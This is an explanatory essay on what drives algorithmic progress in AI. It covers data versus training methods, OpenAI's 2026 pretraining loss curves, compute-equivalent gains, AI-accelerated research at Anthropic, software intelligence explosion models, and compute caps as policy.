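Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. According to Epoch AI's summary, he pointed to how much AI companies spend on data and to the shift from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text, much of it chosen for the tasks on which developers test their models. Anson Ho finds this largely persuasive but notes that some studies show fast progress even when they try to exclude models trained on synthetic data.

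Loss is a poor way to settle the question, because each collection of text has its own irreducible loss and a model does best on text like its training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, instead scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

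At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and better recipes gave 3.7×. The combined gain is roughly 1.9× a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a log scale. The effects of data and recipes hardly interacted, and a model that simply added the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This is good evidence that, in small models, a better recipe helps even without better data. It is weaker evidence on whether either gain depends on compute, and there are reasons to expect both to change with scale. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they can learn from poor text as well as good. Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments support this. The tests probably also favour data, since researchers can select training text that resembles exam questions. The comparison starts in 2019 with a transformer,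 so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the one change of method for which there is strong evidence that the gain grows with scale.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. In line with the bottleneck explanation, they think it helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. A test at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure the value of a technique that keeps a run of 10^25 FLOP from failing.

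Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much smaller historical gain from data, 3× or less, and leave it out of their total. They cite a comparison of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but the newest did much better. The two estimates cover different periods and use different measures, so they do not directly conflict.

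Nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better-optimised software and 8× from better data. These factors multiply to the right total, but many other sets of factors would too.

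Data and methods are also hard to separate, because part of the gain needs both. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that the practice problems used in reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method that uses them, and that better algorithms produce better synthetic text.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

A dispute over how to attribute progress is under way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure companies could use to set safety limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own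 codebase fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's post appears to credit research. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post raises the possibility of "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as early as 2027. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, which let it combine two years of ordinary research with a stock of unused compute in several larger runs a few months apart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around that time as the product of two years of research.

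If gw is right, there is no good way to divide the progress between research and compute here either, because the research would have lowered the loss less without the larger runs, which weren't possible until the research was done.

Even the size of the improvement in compute-equivalent terms is uncertain. The overfeed.news summary gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If the scaling exponent is 0.10, that fall is equivalent to 6 times as much compute with an irreducible loss of zero, 17 times with 0.3, and 95 times with 0.5. To divide the improvement between causes, outsiders would also need to know how much compute each model used and how well the old methods would have done with the same amount.

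Some of the apparent turn could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and that the published losses may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

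Mowshowitz observes that the loss curve is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December, and in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he also points out that this kind of loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A complete explanation of falling loss would therefore leave out much of the recent progress.

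### Better methods and the demand for compute

All these calculations treat the amount of compute as given, but developers decide how much to buy, and better methods affect that decision. A more efficient method gets the same result with less compute. Whether developers then spend less depends on how much a better result is worth.

Suppose a developer pays p for each unit of compute C, and a method with a constant gain A gives it effective compute of A × C. If the developer needs only a fixed level of performance, a tenfold gain cuts its spending to a tenth. Suppose instead that the value of the model rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The developer then maximises

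B × ln(A × C) − p × C

where B measures how valuable improvement is. The best choice is C = B/p. The gain A has dropped out, so the developer spends the same as before and gets a better model. If the value rises faster than that, for example as the square root of effective compute, the best C grows in proportion to A, and a tenfold gain in efficiency leads to ten times as much spending.

A gain that grows with scale raises spending even in the logarithmic case. If the gain is k × C^s, effective compute is k × C^(1+s), and the best choice becomes

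C = B × (1 + s)/p

For the switch from the LSTM to the modern transformer, s is about 0.39, so the developer would buy 39% more compute. The transformer makes each further doubling of the budget more valuable, as well as the compute the developer already had.

Magic reports that it made training more efficient and then spent more on it. It says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with a run that cost about $0.5 million and used, by its estimate, a fiftieth of the compute. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, and says it will keep scaling up.

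The effect is harder to isolate for the industry as a whole, because companies also had other reasons to invest. Ho and colleagues note a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared, and link it to the new emphasis on scaling language models after GPT-2. If developers paid for larger runs partly because of the transformer, then some of the progress that a Shapley analysis attributes to compute was an indirect result of a better method.

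## Can methods keep improving if training compute stops growing?

Training compute might stop growing because chips, electricity or money run short, or because governments limit it. Whether methods would keep improving depends partly on how much compute they need to work well, since some methods give their largest gains only in large training runs. It also depends on how much compute researchers need to find and test new methods.

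The compute needed to discover a method can be very different from the compute needed to benefit from it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute, yet the transformer took little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat them in about three and a half hours.

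The gain was already obvious at that scale. The smaller of the paper's two transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with an older translation system that did no better despite taking 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 20 times as much compute.

### The compute behind today's methods

Barnett listed 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those they inherited from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute of every model its researchers had trained, and noted the combined speed of their chips. Some examples:

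| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | not given |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales numbers between layers | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data inside the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
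| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

Nine of the 36 took almost no compute. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a full model to check the result. They can still require a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO took the equivalent of about 50 H100s for a short time.

Barnett then found that limiting research to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

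The count leaves out a lot of compute. Published papers describe the experiments that worked, and Barnett did not include failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, or later tests at larger scale. The count also omits methods that closed companies keep secret and all post-training methods. On the other hand, the researchers had no compute cap. With less compute, they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner, so the totals may be higher than what they needed.

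Blocking half of the innovations would not necessarily block half of the progress, because the list counts RMSNorm, which saved about 9% in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, as equal to the transformer. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. The transformer would have fit easily under either cap, so by that measure the caps might have blocked much less than half of the progress.

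The past may be a poor guide because research is using more compute. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), while chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Eight H100s would need about ten years for that, again at 40% of peak speed. Some of the growth may be due to researchers having more compute available.

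### When small tests mislead

Small experiments are useful only if their results hold in large runs. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites this as a reason research might need big experiments. If so, a cap on the size of experiments would prevent researchers from finding the few promising ideas that work at large scale.

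Good ideas can also fail in small tests. Ho suggests that training from human feedback and training models to reason would have been a waste of time with a model like GPT-2, although both became very important for larger models. People may have had these ideas early but needed larger models to find out whether they worked.

Even if a method helps at every scale, its benefit can be hard to detect in a small run. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture of experts improves compute efficiency by 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. At a scaling exponent of 0.10, the smaller gain lowers the reducible loss by about 1% and the larger one by about 13%. Imperfect settings could easily hide a 1% difference. Forethought therefore argues that more compute can partly replace "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas deserve a proper test.

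Researchers do not have to test everything at full scale, though. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports Davidson's objection that they can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that an experiment on hundreds of H100s now counts as small next to a frontier run, yet it is far beyond what most independent researchers can afford.

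The history of the transformer supports Davidson more than Josephson, since a few hours on eight modern chips would have been enough to test it. But such small tests can mislead. The 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data looked right in small runs and went uncorrected for two years.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If compute stopped growing, companies could still add research labour, either people or AI systems. How much this would help depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for research output Y, with labour L and experiment compute K equally important, is

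Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and increases only labour:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10× labour | With 100× labour | With 10,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

If compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double output, because researchers lack the compute to run more experiments. In this debate, "complements" usually means that σ is below 1. That is stricter than the condition given at the start, which holds even at σ = 2, where more compute still makes an extra researcher more useful.

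Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results from two versions of their model. When they measured compute as a company's total research compute, as in their baseline version, the estimate implied that labour and compute are substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments near the frontier scale that the company could run, it implied that the two are complements.

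This is probably because the two versions describe the same decade very differently. Companies' research compute grew enormously, but so did the size of a frontier training run. A company with 100 times as much compute can run 100 times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more frontier-sized ones if frontier runs have also become 100 times larger.

If most valuable methods have gains that stay constant across scales, small experiments are enough and the baseline version is closer to the truth, but if gains depend strongly on scale, researchers need experiments near the frontier. In practice they probably need experiments of intermediate size, since scaling laws let them extrapolate part of the way. The estimates cannot show how far researchers can extrapolate, because the data cover only four companies and involve much guesswork.

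### AI research inside the companies

AI companies are now running a version of this experiment on themselves, as their own models do more of the research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, measured the effect on labour alone. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. With Anthropic's Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. But researchers can check a faster script with little compute, so we can learn little from the task about ideas that need large runs.

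The most detailed outside account of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4× if the analysis includes other companies' models.

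METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026) derives this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If training compute contributes c and methods contribute m, both in logarithms, then doubling the total while c stays the same requires methods to contribute 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. That is 3 times as much if compute and methods had contributed equally, and 2.5 times if methods had contributed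 twice as much as compute.

Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Methods depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

This calculation assumes that experiment compute did not speed up as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

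software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If research compute also grows tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. On a log scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the speedup and the extra compute for 45%, which reduces METR's 80% to about 44%.

Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what would have been sensible for Anthropic to do. Josh You puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That makes a large increase plausible, but the figure covers all compute and infrastructure, not just experiments. If extra chips had become harder to get, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

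The split also has the problem described in the previous section. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the speed-up from that compute depended on both the AI and the compute. If compute were fixed, the more useful number would be 3.5×, the speed-up from AI alone in this example.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding is also weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because a company that quadruples its spending on compute every year is unlikely to run short of compute for experiments.

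### A software intelligence explosion

The debate over fixed compute matters most for a scenario called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve its methods. Better methods make the AI systems more capable or more numerous, which speeds up further improvements, all on the same hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current rate into one year.

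In the usual model, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If R is the total effort and A the efficiency of the methods,

A = R^r

Once AI does the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A, because twice the efficiency provides twice as much AI labour on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^((r − 1)/r). If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take:

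| Returns r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last until progress reaches some physical limit. Below 1, progress gradually slows. This simple version assumes that research needs only AI labour, so it leaves out the shortage of experiments described above.

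Researchers commonly estimate r from the past:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)/(growth rate of research inputs)

Scale-dependent methods can inflate estimates of how much progress comes from research. In Davidson's hypothetical example, researchers discover the mixture of experts when training runs use 10^22 FLOP. Companies then scale up to 10^25 FLOP, where the method gives a 4× gain, and the estimate attributes the full gain to research. Interpolating between the two gains he gives puts the method's gain at only about 1.8× at 10^22 FLOP. The rest came from larger training runs, which would not be available in a software-only explosion.

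Josephson argues for this objection from history, and roughly estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better methods. Ho adds that, as far as he knows, no existing model of the explosion treats growth in training compute as a source of measured software progress. These models could therefore greatly overstate what research effort achieves.

Davidson accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is small, because he guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his example from the previous section, testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget lowers the measured gain only from about 3.3× to 2.5×.

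His invented methods depend quite strongly on scale. Their gain rises as compute to the power 0.26, not far below the fitted exponent of 0.33 for the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer. Even so, the correction lowers the growth rate by only 24%, to ln 2.5, and lowers r by the same percentage.

A 24% fall in r can still change the model's prediction if r is near the threshold. If research inputs grew 2.7× a year, r would drop from about 1.2 to 0.92, and the model would predict a fizzle instead of an explosion. If inputs grew 2× a year, r would drop from 1.7 to 1.3, and the model would still predict an explosion.

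Other uncertainties are much larger. Ho's 80% interval for software progress runs from 2× to 50× a year, and r varies by a factor of more than five across that range. Many earlier estimates of r used 3× a year. Replacing that with Ho's best guess of 10× would roughly double r, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3, and would more than cancel Davidson's correction.

Davidson's reply holds only if companies measure progress this way. It does not apply to estimates of r from long historical records, which compare today's methods with much older ones. To settle the matter, he wants AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's compute, and how much compute the previous year's methods would need to match that performance.

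Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. None of them measures compute-equivalent gain, though the third could help test Tadepalli's argument.

### Would the supply of new methods run out?

Testing this year's methods at last year's compute still does not show what several years without growth would be like. Researchers found those methods while compute was growing, and some may have come from seeing larger models fail, so the test could be too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, because the company chose its 2026 methods to work well at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With fixed compute, it would have looked for methods that suit 10^25 FLOP.

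Forethought describes the supply of new methods as a series of pools. Each pool contains the methods that start to matter at a certain scale, and growth in compute opens new pools. If compute stops growing, researchers gradually use up the pools that are already open.

The evidence can raise or lower expectations. It lowers them because past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, extended to 2025, Forethought compares an efficiency gain of 21,400× since 2017 (doubling about every 7 months) with a gain of only 155× if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Nearly all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

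But if each scale has its own pool of improvements, past progress is a weaker guide to future progress. A scale that developers have only just reached might offer many more improvements than earlier ones did. Forethought adds that an explosion starting after training runs reach 10^32 FLOP might produce many methods that are out of reach at 10^27.

This argument gives more reason to doubt low estimates than to believe high ones. Nobody has counted the useful methods at each scale, and the historical record contains only two large changes that depended on scale. But one of them, the better split of compute between model size and data, shows that developers can miss a large gain for years after reaching the scale where it starts to matter.

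Ho considers other ways around the limit, such as finding many scale-invariant improvements or a method with a very large gain at today's compute. He thinks both are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but a large population of capable AI researchers might succeed where people have not. Better training data might also keep models improving on fixed compute. After looking into the subject, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

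### Limits on compute

These arguments are relevant to how well governments could slow AI development by limiting compute. Limiting the size of the largest training run restricts which methods are useful, and limiting research compute restricts which ones people discover.

Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match the capability of today's largest runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in less than six years. The proposal therefore calls for a ban on some AI research as well. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the rate Forethought gives for when compute stays constant, catching up would take nearly ten years. The cap would then work better than its drafters expected, and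 the case for restricting research would be weaker.

But the effect of a cap also depends partly on how fast smaller training runs catch up with larger ones. Scher's median estimate was 16× a year, and at that rate a capped run would match today's largest in a little over two years. Some of this progress comes from distilling larger models. Under a cap, developers could still distil existing large models but couldn't train new ones.

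Scale-dependence makes it harder to carry out the opposite policy, in which compute keeps growing while governments hold back research on methods. Forethought's example is a plan called AI 2040, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. As runs grew, good methods would become easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because it might still beat the LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a well-built one.

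Limits on research compute are a separate policy, and the evidence on them is mixed. Tadepalli calculates that experiments account for nearly half of progress, which supports such limits. Barnett's catalogue suggests that they would have to be very tight to have much effect, though a cap might have more effect later if experiments keep getting larger. Barnett also infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for the necessary experiments.

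Sanderson and colleagues stress that hardware limits cannot stop all progress, because methods such as layer normalization and rotary encoding help even small models. They want governments to follow and perhaps guide research on algorithms as well as control chips. Forethought reaches nearly the opposite conclusion: because the gains from better algorithms can depend on scale, a cap on training runs reduces the need to monitor research.

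Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, sees more value in hardware controls. He expects them to slow progress by making the largest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm. DeepSeek-V3's developers had limited access to advanced chips, yet they trained it with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls cannot keep a country from building models near the frontier. Josephson points out that the most valuable methods in DeepSeek-V3 were ones that work best at scale, and its training still took 2.8 million chip-hours.
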